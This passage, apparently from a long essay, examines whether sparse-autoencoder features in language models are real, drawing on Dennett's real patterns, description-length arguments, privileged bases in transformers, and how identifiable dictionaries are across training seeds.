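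The result assumes that all coordinates have the same variance. If 100 of them held 95% of the variance and the dictionary captured only those, it could save at most 800 bits, because each coordinate originally takes 8 bits. The result also assumes that quantisation is fine enough for the steps between stored values to be small even compared with the residual. Otherwise, a narrower spread saves less than the formula predicts. The code also records the order of the 64 active latents, although order doesn't affect their sum.

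The comparison also depends on sample size. With 10,000 tokens, the dictionary alone would take 13,107 bits per token, more than the bit map. It would be odd if a network's features became real when somebody collected more text. Dennett avoids this by treating a frame as a window on an indefinitely larger body of data, so the long-run description length is what counts.

The same arithmetic applies to a single latent. Its direction takes up 8,000 bits of the dictionary. If the latent is active on 4,000 tokens, which is about average here, that adds 2 bits to each use, for a total of 24. If it is active on only ten tokens, each use takes 822 bits, and to break even the latent has to shorten the description of the residual by that much each time. A dead latent adds 8,000 bits to the dictionary without shortening any residual.

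### Description length in probing and in SAEs

Researchers were applying description length to language models before SAEs became popular. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used it to address the problem that a flexible probe can memorise its labels. A sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender uses a probe to transmit them, and the total description length includes the bits needed to convey the probe itself. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with two sets of labels. One gave each word's true part of speech, and the other gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred.

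On ELMo's lowest layer, the ordinary probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the true ones, at 96.3% against 93.7%. But the true tags had a shorter code length, at 163 kilobits against 267, and needed a much smaller probe. The training method removes unnecessary neurons. The probe's two hidden layers began with 1,000 neurons each and ended with 33 and 49 for the true tags, but 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but code length was never shorter for them. This fits Millhouse's criterion well, since both sets of tags can be read from the activations, but only the true ones can be read by a short program.

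In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied the principle to SAEs. They proposed that, among SAEs whose error stays within a fixed tolerance, researchers choose the one with the shortest description, not the sparsest one. If k of m latents are active and each activation takes B bits, the description length per token is at most k(B + log₂ m).

Their main argument is that sparsity favors splitting features pointlessly. Suppose that "red" and "circle" each apply to 10% of inputs, independently. With one latent for each, saying which are active takes 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits per input. A second dictionary might have three latents, for red circles, other red things and other circles. It is sparser, with 0.19 active latents on average instead of 0.20, and it reconstructs the data equally well. But it needs H(0.01) + 2 × H(0.09) = 0.954 bits, so the two-latent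 dictionary gives the shorter description. If red circles made up 8% of all inputs, the three latents would need only 0.685 bits, and a separate latent for red circles would be justified. This partly answers Smith's objection to larger catalogues, because description length counts the bits needed for each new entry.

They tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs of different sizes to the same reconstruction error and compared the code lengths. The wide, very sparse SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits, while narrow ones with many active latents learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest code was in between, and its latents looked like pen strokes, which could be parts of several digits. This result is attractive, but it comes from small images where people already agree what the sensible parts are.

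### The choice of code and the tolerated error

An instrumentalist can object that a description has a length only relative to a code, and that researchers choose the code. In the invented dictionary, for example, the order of the 64 active latents is irrelevant, so a better code would transmit only the set. There are 64! possible orders, and log₂ 64! is about 296, so this code uses about 296 fewer bits per token. That lowers the description length to 1,243 bits and the break-even point to about 82%. A dictionary that explains 85% of the variance is therefore a real pattern under the better code but not under the original one.

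The choice of code can even change whether clusters or sums of directions compress activations better. Suppose a researcher uses K-means to sort the same activations into 16,384 groups. Naming a token's group takes 14 bits, and listing the groups' averages adds 131 bits a token, for a total of 145. If K-means explains 75% of the variance, towards the lower end of what stefanhex found on real activations, it saves 1,000 bits, for a net gain of 855. The SAE that explains 95% gains 622 bits with the ordered code, which is less than K-means, and 918 with the unordered code, which is more.

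A realist can reply with a theorem of algorithmic information theory: for any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same data differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. With enough data the constant hardly matters, and in any case Dennett's criterion concerns whether a short description exists. This is a good defence of the claim that the activations contain *some* real pattern. It helps less in choosing between dictionaries, because no general method can find the shortest description, so researchers have to compare the particular codes they have.

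The published numbers also depend on how much error is tolerated. Ayonrinde and colleagues' example was an SAE for GPT-2, with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits for each active latent's value. It needs 1,405 bits a token, while sending the layer's 768 numbers directly takes 5,376, nearly four times as many. But the SAE explained 93% of the variance, and the receiver never gets the other 7%, as they acknowledge. If the receiver must have the exact activations, the residual has to be sent too. Under the assumptions of the invented example, the residual would take about 1,473 fewer bits than the activations themselves. Subtracting the 1,405 bits for the latents leaves a saving of 68 bits, just over 1%, before counting the dictionary.

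(They also gave 13,993 bits for the opposite extreme, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. By their own formula the figure should be about 2,006. They appear to have multiplied the 7 bits by the index cost instead of adding them. The SAE still wins, and neither figure includes the dictionary, which would have an entry for every possible text, like Dennett's system of names.)

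Dennett accepts that the right tolerance depends on the purpose. People may want every dot, need to know only that a frame is "bar code with 25% noise", or ignore the noise altogether. That makes sense for pictures, where the observer decides which details matter. For a network, whether the missing 7% is noise depends on whether later layers use it, and a researcher can't settle that by choosing a tolerance. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow for a better measure, in which the tolerance limits how much worse the network's predictions get when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the true activation.

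### Patterns in the data or in the network

The SAEs that found pen strokes were trained on MNIST images rather than a network's activations, so the strokes are a pattern in how people write digits. A language model's activations also reflect the structure of its input text, as in the Wikipedia example, so a dictionary could satisfy Dennett's criterion and still reveal little about what the model has learned.

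Voita and Titov's experiments provide some evidence that this can happen. They compared ELMo with a version in which random weights replaced everything above the lowest layer. For part-of-speech labels, the code was 483 kilobits long with the lowest layer alone, 273 with the random layers on top, and 209 with the trained first layer. The random layers therefore accounted for most of the improvement, presumably because even random weights mix in information about neighbouring words. Training shortened the code further, and its effect was clearer in code length than in accuracy, which was 95.7% for the random version and 97.8% for the trained one.

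Dennett recognised that different processes can produce the same pattern. In another set of frames, he scattered dots so that they were densest around five centres and thinned out gradually on either side. He then repeatedly placed a window three dots high at random positions and gave all the dots in it the majority colour. This created sharp edges, and the result looked much like the bar code, although no rule about ten black and ten white dots had produced it. Fodor would want to know which process produced the frames. Dennett thinks it can be rational to ignore the difference and describe both sets as bar code.

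That is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the dots, but not for an auditor, who wants to know about the program that made them. An SAE's sparsity penalty could act like Dennett's sharpening, turning gradual variation in the activations into latents that seem crisp. Compression is therefore decent evidence that the activations have structure, but weak evidence that the network computes with the dictionary's particular units.

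A natural remedy is to compress something that belongs to the network, such as its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) does this with attribution-based parameter decomposition, which searches for components that add up to the network's weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input and each as simple as possible. A short description of this kind would be about the mechanism, so the pen-stroke objection would have much less force, though the choice of code would still matter.

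### Grammar as a real pattern

Linguists have had a similar argument about grammar. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) argued that language models are relevant to the study of language but do not make linguistic theory unnecessary. They treated grammatical structures as real patterns in Dennett's sense. On this account, a linguistic theory is a good high-level description of what speakers and language models do, and can be true of them even if no circuit in a brain or a network corresponds to it.

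Ryan Nefdt and Ladyman, who co-authored the stricter criterion, replied in a commentary that this might have Dennett backwards. In the Game of Life a simple rule produces complicated patterns, whereas Futrell and Mahowald use a tidy theory to describe a messy system. Nefdt and Ladyman also asked whether the patterns are in the language or in the head. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answered that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though they have never thought about it, so their heads probably contain no particular item for that belief. Attributing it to them still helps to predict what they will say.

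This seems right as a reading of Dennett, and it shows how little his realism implies about mechanism. If grammar is real in a language model only in the way that the belief about the moon is real in a person, then a researcher could search for a grammar latent and find nothing without refuting the claim about grammar. Another commentator, Raphaël Millière, hoped that interpretability research could establish which algorithms language models use. Futrell and Mahowald welcomed the research but doubted the answers would be so clean, and they warned that an overly expressive method can find structure that isn't there.

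According to a University of Maryland summary, two other critics, Jeff Lidz and Katherine Howitt, argued that formal theory explains both the character of human languages and the course of children's learning better than language models do. Futrell and Mahowald say they don't want to replace formal theory. Dennett's criterion doesn't require a choice between grammars and statistical models either, since both can be shorter than a list of sentences.

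### Two patterns in the same data

Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a noisy frame. Jones uses the simple bar code and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones calls noise, so he uses a more complicated rule and makes fewer mistakes. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones answers he is getting just as rich with much less work. For Dennett, both patterns are real, and each bettor can choose how to trade simplicity against accuracy.

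Davidson thought that rival descriptions of a person's beliefs were like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks rival descriptions can disagree in substance. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella and are right about equally often. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Dennett says, Brown's interpretation isn't necessarily better, because Jones may have been right in just as many cases where Brown was wrong. There may be no further fact about what Ella really believed.

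Similarly, two dictionaries could compress a model's activations equally well even though one has a "deception" latent that is active on a certain conversation and the other has no such latent. This is realistic because training an SAE twice on the same activations can produce different latents. In the 1990s, the philosopher James McAllister raised the general problem that data contain many patterns, and scientists need some way to tell which of them are evidence of a phenomenon in the world.

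Dennett concedes that a close look at the details just before Ella acted would have favoured Brown, but he says that anyone who looks that closely has stopped describing her in terms of beliefs. Interpretability researchers studying a network, by contrast, have no reason to stay at the higher level. Before the model acts, they can check which of the two dictionaries better describes what the next layer does.

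Such a check would not always identify a single best description. For activations spread evenly over a flat disc, every pair of perpendicular axes gives an equally short code. If the later layers also treat the pairs alike, the choice between them is a matter of convention, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, and there is nothing left to discover about which pair the network really uses.

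## Whether features depend on a choice of basis

Mathematicians call a set of axes, such as the pair chosen for the disc, a basis. A basis is privileged if the network's operations or training treat it differently from rotated versions of it. Only some parts of a neural network have a privileged basis.

### Rotations that cancel out

Suppose one layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₁ and the next multiplies the result by W₂, with nothing in between. The output is W₂W₁x. Now let R be a rotation and R⁻¹ its inverse. If we replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹, the output is W₂R⁻¹RW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x for every input. This property is called rotational symmetry. The replacement does change the values passed between the layers, so a coordinate that was high for French text may now be a blend of several old coordinates. Where rotational symmetry holds, the computation therefore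 gives no reason to single out individual coordinates.

An elementwise nonlinearity, a nonlinear function that a layer applies to each coordinate separately, breaks the symmetry. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, ReLU turns x = (1, −1) into (1, 0). A rotation by 45 degrees sends (a, b) to (0.71a − 0.71b, 0.71a + 0.71b). Rotating x first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The rotation no longer cancels, because undoing it after the ReLU gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

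Swapping two neurons along with their weights doesn't change what a ReLU network computes, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights. The order of the neurons and the scale of their activations are therefore arbitrary, but the directions of their axes are not.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer's clearest privileged basis is in its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each MLP computes weighted sums of the residual stream, applies a nonlinearity to each sum separately to get its neurons' activations, and adds weighted sums of these activations back to the stream.

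Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because every layer reads from it and writes to it through a matrix that could be adjusted to cancel any rotation of the stream. This is unusual. ResNets, image-recognition networks that also keep a running total of layer outputs, apply nonlinearities to the total or whenever a layer reads it.

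Attention heads, which move information between tokens, don't privilege a basis either. A head multiplies one token's activation by a matrix to get a query and another's by a second matrix to get a key, and only the dot product of the two affects how much information moves. Rotating all the queries and keys together leaves every dot product unchanged. The softmax function that follows is nonlinear, but it acts on the dot products for different tokens, not on the coordinates of a query.

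Normalisation is a borderline case. LayerNorm, a common version, subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates from each of them, divides by their spread and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned constant. These separate constants privilege the axes slightly. A version that only divides by the activation's overall size, with one constant for all coordinates, treats every rotated basis alike. Without normalisation, R could be any invertible matrix, but because this version depends on the activation's length, an R that stretches some directions and squashes others would change the output.

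The optimiser, the rule that changes the weights during training, can privilege a basis too. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to that weight. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each change by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradients. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.1), then, ignoring the minus sign for moving downhill, gradient descent moves almost entirely along the first axis, while Adam moves equally along both, in the direction (1, 1). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.64, 0.78), and Adam again moves along (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. Rotating the axes therefore turns Adam's step by 45 degrees, even though the problem is the same.

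### Outlier coordinates

Nothing in the algebra should make any coordinate of the residual stream stand out, but Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. If features had arbitrary directions, each would contribute roughly 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, or about 3% in the 1,280-coordinate model they studied. Instead, a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates.

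They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is high when a few values in a set are much more extreme than the rest. If every feature had an arbitrary direction, the coordinates of one token's activation should have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a bell curve. The real figure was far higher, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they looked at the same activations in randomly rotated axes. (A value of 3 doesn't prove that a basis is unprivileged, because features that are not sparse could produce it too.)

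Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all rotated axes alike didn't remove the outliers. To test whether rounding errors in computer arithmetic were the cause, the researchers rotated the whole trained model, and its predictions hardly changed. They then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all the layers shared one rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream and appeared in the layers' own coordinates. When each reading and writing step had its own rotation, the outliers almost vanished, and the model predicted text as well as the original.

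So a transformer doesn't need these special coordinates to work. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected, by elimination, that the Adam optimizer causes them, though they didn't claim to have proved it. Training a small language model with each optimizer supports their suspicion, because the outliers appear with Adam but not with gradient descent plus momentum.

Adam can have a similar effect inside attention heads. Singh (2026, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*) trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. In one model of each pair, Singh applied a random rotation to each head's queries and keys, so the two models started with different weights but computed the same function. Both received the same data in the same order. With gradient descent, they kept computing the same function, apart from numerical noise. With Adam, after one step their outputs differed about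 ten thousand times as much as those of a control pair whose starting weights differed by a tiny random amount.

By the end, the matrices that determine where the heads attend were 56% apart. Rotating the queries and keys can't change these matrices, so the two models had learned different computations. So the choice of axes can affect what a network learns even when it makes no difference to what the network computes.

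### Whether features lie on the axes

Even when a layer has a privileged basis, its features need not align with the axes. "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al.) treats a privileged basis only as an incentive for features to align, and superposition works against that incentive. For example, the neuron that responded to both Korean text and HTTP requests was in a layer with a privileged basis.

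Zhou and Klindt (2026) proved in *Complete or Sparse* that, under rather special conditions, each neuron will represent exactly one of the variables behind the data. The conditions are roughly that the variables are sparse, there are as many neurons as variables, activations can't be negative, and training favours small activations. In their experiments, networks whose activations could be negative learned mixtures of the variables instead. A language model that stores more features than it has neurons would not meet the second condition.

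Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, showed that the choice of axes can matter even if no single set is correct. They trained an image classifier to 92% accuracy, then went through it layer by layer, applying a random rotation just before each layer's nonlinearity, freezing that layer and retraining the later ones. Retraining couldn't make up for the rotations, and the network did about as badly as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

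When two classifiers were trained from different random starting weights, even the best one-to-one matching between their neurons was far from perfect. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely improved the match. At every width except the narrowest, two trained networks matched worse than two untrained ones.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image classifiers with different designs and training data, and found that their axes align more closely than expected by chance. This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' finding, since two networks' neurons can match better than they would if the axes were rotated and still differ greatly.

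For language models, the broadest test is in de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They matched each coordinate of one model's residual stream with the most similar coordinate of another model's, and measured how well the pairs correlated on new sentences. They then repeated this after rotating one model's axes. Across 12 pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny, but the original axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs. The best rotation they could find gave a far higher correlation than the original axes.

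The order was the same when they replaced the second model with linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. So a single coordinate of the residual stream is slightly more informative than a random direction, but reading the stream one coordinate at a time would miss most of the information it contains.

The advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew during training. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes privileged axes to the constraints of the task, which leave only a few good solutions. de Varda and colleagues point out that existing theory of this kind needs an elementwise nonlinearity, which the residual stream lacks. They suggest that the stream's coordinates might inherit their tuning from MLP neurons, through output weights that Adam adjusts individually.

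### Directions without axes

Features that don't lie on the axes may still exist independently of the choice of basis. In the earlier toy layer, "pont" had a component of 4.98 along the French direction. If we rotated the axes so that the first one ran along this direction, the direction's coordinates would change from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (1, 0, 0), and those of "pont" from (3.1, 3.9, 2.0) to (4.98, −0.14, 2.0). French would then look like a single neuron, but the component would still be 4.98. Changing the basis changes the coordinates but not the direction or the component along it.

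A direction can even be special independently of the axes. The last step of a language model compares the activation with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and rotating the residual stream rotates these vectors with it. In a 2026 forum post, Guda proposes calling a residual stream's organisation around the predicted token's vector "privileged", although this involves no fixed axes. Guda finds that the vector lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which activations vary most. Being nearly perpendicular isn't surprising on its own, since two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular.

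It is harder to say why some directions should count as features and others not. Elhage and colleagues thought that "cat" and "car" are features, and "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" are mixtures of them. But adding the two mixtures and halving the result gives "cat", so someone who started with the mixtures could say that "cat" is the composite one.

### Grue emeralds and Minnesotan weather

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem about ordinary words. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet the first claim implies that emeralds nobody examines before 2030 are green, and the second implies that they are blue.

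Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words the language treats as basic, so we can't reject "grue" on that ground. Suppose a language has the basic words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the colours. Its speakers would define "green" as grue if someone examines it before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more successful predictions. That makes the difference depend on the history of our language, which an instrumentalist about features could accept.

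The philosopher David Miller used weather to argue that even the number of mistakes in a description depends on the vocabulary used to count them. One language describes the weather as hot or not, rainy or not, and windy or not. Another keeps "hot" but replaces "rainy" with "Minnesotan", which means both hot and rainy or neither, and "windy" with "Arizonan", which means both hot and windy or neither. Each language can express everything the other can. Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy, and there were two forecasts.

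| | Hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's weather | yes, yes, yes | | yes, yes, yes | |
| Forecast A | no, yes, yes | 1 | no, no, no | 3 |
| Forecast B | no, no, no | 3 | no, yes, yes | 1 |

Forecast A is closer to the truth in the first language, and forecast B is closer in the second. Miller concluded that whether one false theory is closer to the truth than another depends on the language, at least if being closer means making fewer mistakes.

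Counting active latents has the same weakness. An activation that contains only "cat" has one active item in the cat-and-car vocabulary and two in the vocabulary of mixtures. If it contains equal amounts of "cat" and "car", the counts are reversed. A single activation therefore can't show which vocabulary is sparser.

### What sparse data can settle

Many activations together can favor one basis over another. Suppose that "cat" and "car" have perpendicular directions and that each is present, with strength 1, on 10% of tokens, independently of the other. Then 9% of tokens contain only "cat", 9% only "car" and 1% both. Describing a token takes an average of 0.20 active directions in the cat-and-car basis (0.09 + 0.09 + 2 × 0.01), but 0.37 in a basis made of the mixtures "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" (2 × 0.18 + 0.01). This difference depends on how often "cat" and "car" occur together,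 which is the same whichever basis is used to describe the activations.

The activations in this example vary by the same amount in every direction of the plane, so a method that uses only variance couldn't single out any of them. But the shape of the distribution differs by direction. Kurtosis, this time calculated over many tokens along one direction, is 8.1 along "cat" or "car" and 5.6 halfway between them. Rotating the axes doesn't change these figures. If the activations formed a round, bell-shaped cloud, kurtosis would be 3 in every direction, so no direction would stand out.

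So a sparse distribution can single out directions even in the residual stream, where the architecture singles out none, and mathematicians have worked out when such directions are unique. But the argument depends on the frequencies. If cats and cars nearly always appeared together in equal amounts, "cat plus car" would be the better unit. The frequencies may also come from the text, as the pen strokes came from handwriting, so later layers do not necessarily read the directions that the data single out.

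### Naturalness and invariance

David Lewis thought that the difference between "green" and "grue" lies in the world and not in our habits of speech. On his view, every collection of things, however gerrymandered, corresponds to some property, but only a few properties are natural. The perfectly natural ones are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined from these. "Green" is more natural than "grue" because its definition is shorter, whichever of the two words a language treats as basic.

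If a network has an equivalent of fundamental physics, it is presumably the weights and the elementwise operations. MLP neurons would then be among the most natural units, and a feature like "French" would need a long definition in terms of them. But a realist about features is looking for something more like "green", a property that is not fundamental but appears in many simple generalisations. She can keep Lewis's idea that some groupings are objectively better than others, but she needs a standard other than distance from the fundamental level.

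A different tradition, associated with the mathematician Hermann Weyl, holds that what is objective is what stays the same under changes of coordinates. In special relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about the length of a train and the duration of its journey, but they all calculate the same spacetime interval, a particular combination of distance and time. Many physicists regard the interval as more basic. By this standard, the component of "pont" along the French direction is objective, but whether coordinate 7 of the residual stream is large is not.

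The standard is too strict if it requires a unit to stay the same under every rotation, because MLP neurons would then not be real. The network applies its nonlinearity to exactly those coordinates, so rotating them is not a symmetry. A sensible test allows only changes that preserve what the network computes. For a ReLU layer, these include reordering and rescaling the neurons, which change a neuron's index and unit of measurement but leave it otherwise unchanged.

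The outlier coordinates are a harder case. Rotating the finished residual stream changes no output, so the computation doesn't depend on those particular axes. After the rotation the outliers are still there, but as directions that no longer line up with the axes. Their original alignment is a trace of training, because Adam's updates depend on the choice of basis, except that reordering coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference. Someone explaining how the network came to be the way it is therefore has good reason to treat the axes as real, but someone explaining what the finished network computes can ignore them.

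SAEs pass this test in part. Rotating all the activations, along with the encoder weights and dictionary directions, preserves the reconstruction error, the latents' values and the lengths of the directions, so the loss stays the same. But stretching one axis tenfold multiplies the squared error along it by 100, which may change the best dictionary. A realist can say that normalisation makes the network itself sensitive to length, which is some reason to measure error in the network's own units.

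The more serious problem is that invariance rules out little. If the activations and the vectors that read them rotate together, a "cat plus car" direction is as invariant as a "cat" direction, and so is any direction picked at random. Two dictionaries with completely different directions can therefore both satisfy the invariance requirement.

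## Many dictionaries for the same activations

Invariance leaves far too many candidates, so a realist must use the data to choose between them. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one answer. For a dictionary, this means that only one set of directions fits, ignoring the order and scale of the latents. Two researchers who study the same layer under the same assumptions should then be able to find the same features. If the features aren't identifiable, one researcher may find a latent for French that the other doesn't, even though neither made a mistake.

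### Rotating the factors of intelligence

Psychologists argued about this problem for much of the twentieth century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and attributed this to a single general ability he called *g*. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone analysed a large set of tests and reported about seven separate abilities, such as verbal comprehension and skill with numbers. Both used forms of factor analysis, which treats each test score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors, plus noise.

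Suppose a vocabulary test has a weight of 0.8 on a verbal factor and 0.2 on a mathematical one, and an arithmetic test has the reverse. If the factors are uncorrelated, the predicted correlation between the tests is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives both tests a weight of 0.71 on the first new factor, which looks like general ability. On the second, vocabulary has a weight of 0.42 and arithmetic −0.42, which looks like a leaning towards words or numbers. The predicted correlation is again 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32, so Thurstone's picture and Spearman's fit the correlations equally well.

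Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation in which each test depends on as few factors as possible, which is a sparsity rule. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that if a rotation can make *g*, the general factor of intelligence, disappear, then *g* is not a thing in the head. Defenders of *g* replied that Thurstone's abilities are themselves positively correlated, so factoring them produces a general factor again. Gould's argument works against the claim that the correlations between tests single out *g*, but it doesn't remove those positive correlations, which are the same under every rotation.

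Autoencoders without a sparsity rule also have many equally good solutions. Wang, Quach and colleagues explain in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) that an autoencoder with fewer latents than the activations have dimensions finds the subspace in which the activations vary most, but any set of axes for that subspace reconstructs them just as well. One remedy is to switch on only the first few latents during training, choosing a random number each time, so that the earliest latents carry the most information. Also requiring the directions to be perpendicular makes the solution unique. But the researcher imposed these constraints, so the uniqueness is not evidence about the network's own units.

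### When sparse data fix the dictionary

Sparse data can do better than correlations, as the "cat" and "car" example showed, but only under certain conditions. The toy dictionary from the beginning had the directions a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1), a₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a₅ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The activation (9, 12, 16) equals both 9a₁ + 20a₅ and 15a₄ + 16a₃. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, but if latent 4 has the label "French", only the second includes French.

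A dictionary's spark is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The toy dictionary has a spark of 3, because a₄ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different descriptions with at most k active latents each. Subtracting one such description from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero, so those directions would be linearly dependent, and the spark would be at most 2k.

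In a space of d dimensions, any d + 1 directions are dependent, so k can't be more than half of d. Real SAEs are usually well within that limit, but this doesn't guarantee a large spark, and computing the spark of a big dictionary is infeasible. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*, a LessWrong post, reports that in practice one SAE dictionary can give several explanations of the same activations with equal sparsity and error.

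A large spark makes the description unique once the dictionary is known. Determining the dictionary itself also requires enough variety in the data. The most general result is in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K out of M directions, that the directions meet a slightly stronger version of the spark condition, and that the data are rich. In rich data, for every choice of K features, the amounts in which they occur together vary freely, so the activations don't all fall on a few lines or planes within the space those features span.

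Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of size M reproduces the activations with K active latents, and no dictionary of any size can do so with fewer. A dictionary smaller than M needs at least 2K active latents for some activations. The theorem doesn't rule out larger dictionaries that also use K active latents, and it doesn't establish whether a real network's activations satisfy the assumptions.

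The network may also not have kept its variables apart. Zhou and Klindt proved for classifiers that the best network preserves what dictionary learning needs to recover every variable if the variables are sparse, the true labelling rule meets the spark condition, and the layer is wide enough for the task. If the layer is too narrow, the best network generally distorts the variables nonlinearly.

### Three colours and three shapes

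Smith's example of coloured shapes shows what happens when the data lack variety. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) also uses it. Suppose a network has six perpendicular directions: r, g and b for red, green and blue, and c, s and t for circle, square and triangle. Every colour and every shape has strength 1, so a red circle gives the activation r + c.

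A dictionary of six latents describes the red circle as 1 of r and 1 of c. A dictionary of the nine combinations describes it as 1.41 of a single latent that points along r + c. Neither makes any error on any of the nine coloured shapes. The amounts add up to 2 with the six latents and 1.41 with the nine, so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations in an SAE with room for all nine. (Description length favours the six, because naming the active latents costs the same either way and the dictionary is shorter.)

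If the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, a pale red circle with a thick outline gives r + 2c. The red-circle latent can get no closer than 1.5r + 1.5c, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. Activating more of the nine latents can't remove the error completely, because each contributes equally to colour and shape. Any sum of them has equal totals of colour and shape, but here the totals are 1 and 2. The nine latents therefore can't describe the activations exactly, although an SAE with a heavy sparsity penalty might still use them because fewer latents would need to be active.

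The six colour and shape latents are the only exact dictionary of their size with at most two latents active at once. This follows from a counting argument, though not quite from Peng and colleagues' theorem, whose richness condition would require some shapes to be both red and green. The activations now fill nine flat sheets, one for each pairing of a colour with a shape, and each sheet must contain at least two latents. Counting a latent once for each sheet it lies in, the total must be at least 18, so six latents must average at least three sheets each. A latent along a colour or a shape lies in three sheets, and any other latent lies in at most one, so all six must lie along colours or shapes.

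The choice between six and nine depends on whether the strengths vary independently in the data, and for many properties of text they may not. For example, a word either is or isn't the last one in a sentence. If a network represents that property with a fixed strength, it might never be possible to tell from the activations whether the property has its own direction.

### The same activations, different seeds

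SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. Only 30% of latents were shared across seeds for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. The effect appeared across three language models, two datasets and several types of SAE, though SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty were more stable than those that keep only the k largest values. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a full list of what the model truly uses.

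To decide whether two latents match, researchers usually compute the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. A common threshold is 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost never that close.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used this threshold in a much larger experiment. They trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active on each token. On average, a latent in one run had a match in about 75% of the other 95 runs. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The 30% figure came from a different model and a dictionary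 eight times as large, so the two results don't directly conflict.

They then removed latents from the reconstructions. Because unstable latents are active less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable latents hardly changed the variance explained and made GPT-2's predictions only slightly worse, while removing far fewer stable ones did much more damage. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words. This is good evidence that the stable latents contribute most to the reconstructions and predictions on average, but removing a latent for something rare and important would also have little effect on an average.

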